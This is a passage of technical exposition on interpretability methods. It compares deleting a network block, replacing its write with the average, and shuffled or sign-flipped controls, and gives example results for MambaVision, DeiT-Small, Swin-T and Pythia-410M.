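Deletion can also make a block look more important than it is. Suppose a block adds (0, 5) to every state. This addition carries no information about the input, but every later block has adapted during training to a second coordinate near 5. Deleting the block moves that coordinate near 0, a value the later blocks have never received, and their outputs may become erratic. For this reason, Veit and colleagues expected deletion to break any network.

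Replacing the write with its average over many inputs avoids this problem, because it keeps the shared (0, 5) and removes only what varies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses this method on attention heads and calls it the conservative choice, since setting outputs to zero makes them look more important than they are. The analyst can also substitute a real write from another input, which keeps the usual amount of variation.

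Some positions in a network may be sensitive to any change. To test for this, Kousar and Zia replaced a block's write with its average and recorded the resulting change in the state. They then shuffled the coordinates of that change, which keeps its length the same, and applied it at the same place. If the real replacement does more harm than the shuffled one, the extra harm comes from the content of the write.

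In the smallest MambaVision model, there was almost no such difference. The 90% interval for its average over blocks was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points, compared with an average loss of 0.34 points per block. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only network, the real replacement was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect an effect of content. The two models differ partly because intervening on MambaVision's blocks did so little damage overall. The share of that damage due to content was similar to the share in Swin-T, another attention-only network.

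Shuffling coordinates can move a very large value into a coordinate that is normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps the size of each one. This is a weaker control because about half of the coordinates still change exactly as they do in the real replacement. Sign flipping would be a useful addition to Kim and Lim's deletion test, where a few large coordinates might account for much of the damage.

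Selective removal and deletion of the connected component also give blocks inputs that do not occur in normal use, such as a state with one earlier write subtracted or one that has passed through blocks 3 and 5 but not 4. Subtracting only part of a write can do more harm than removing whole blocks. In Pythia-410M, deleting the two-block component multiplied perplexity by 11.8, while removing all of blocks 1 and 2 multiplied it by 4.0. The two figures may not cover the same blocks, but a partial deletion can leave behind a write that the missing part would normally correct.

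Suppose an analyst replaces block 16's write with the average. Perplexity rises by 2%, as it does when the same change is applied with randomly flipped signs. This result shows only how sensitive that position is, so it can't tell the analyst what block 16 contributes. The analyst then replaces the writes of blocks 14 to 18 together. Perplexity triples, whereas the sign-flipped version raises it by 20%. The content of these five writes therefore matters, and the components of the pairs within the group can help show whether block 16 supplies something that the others use.
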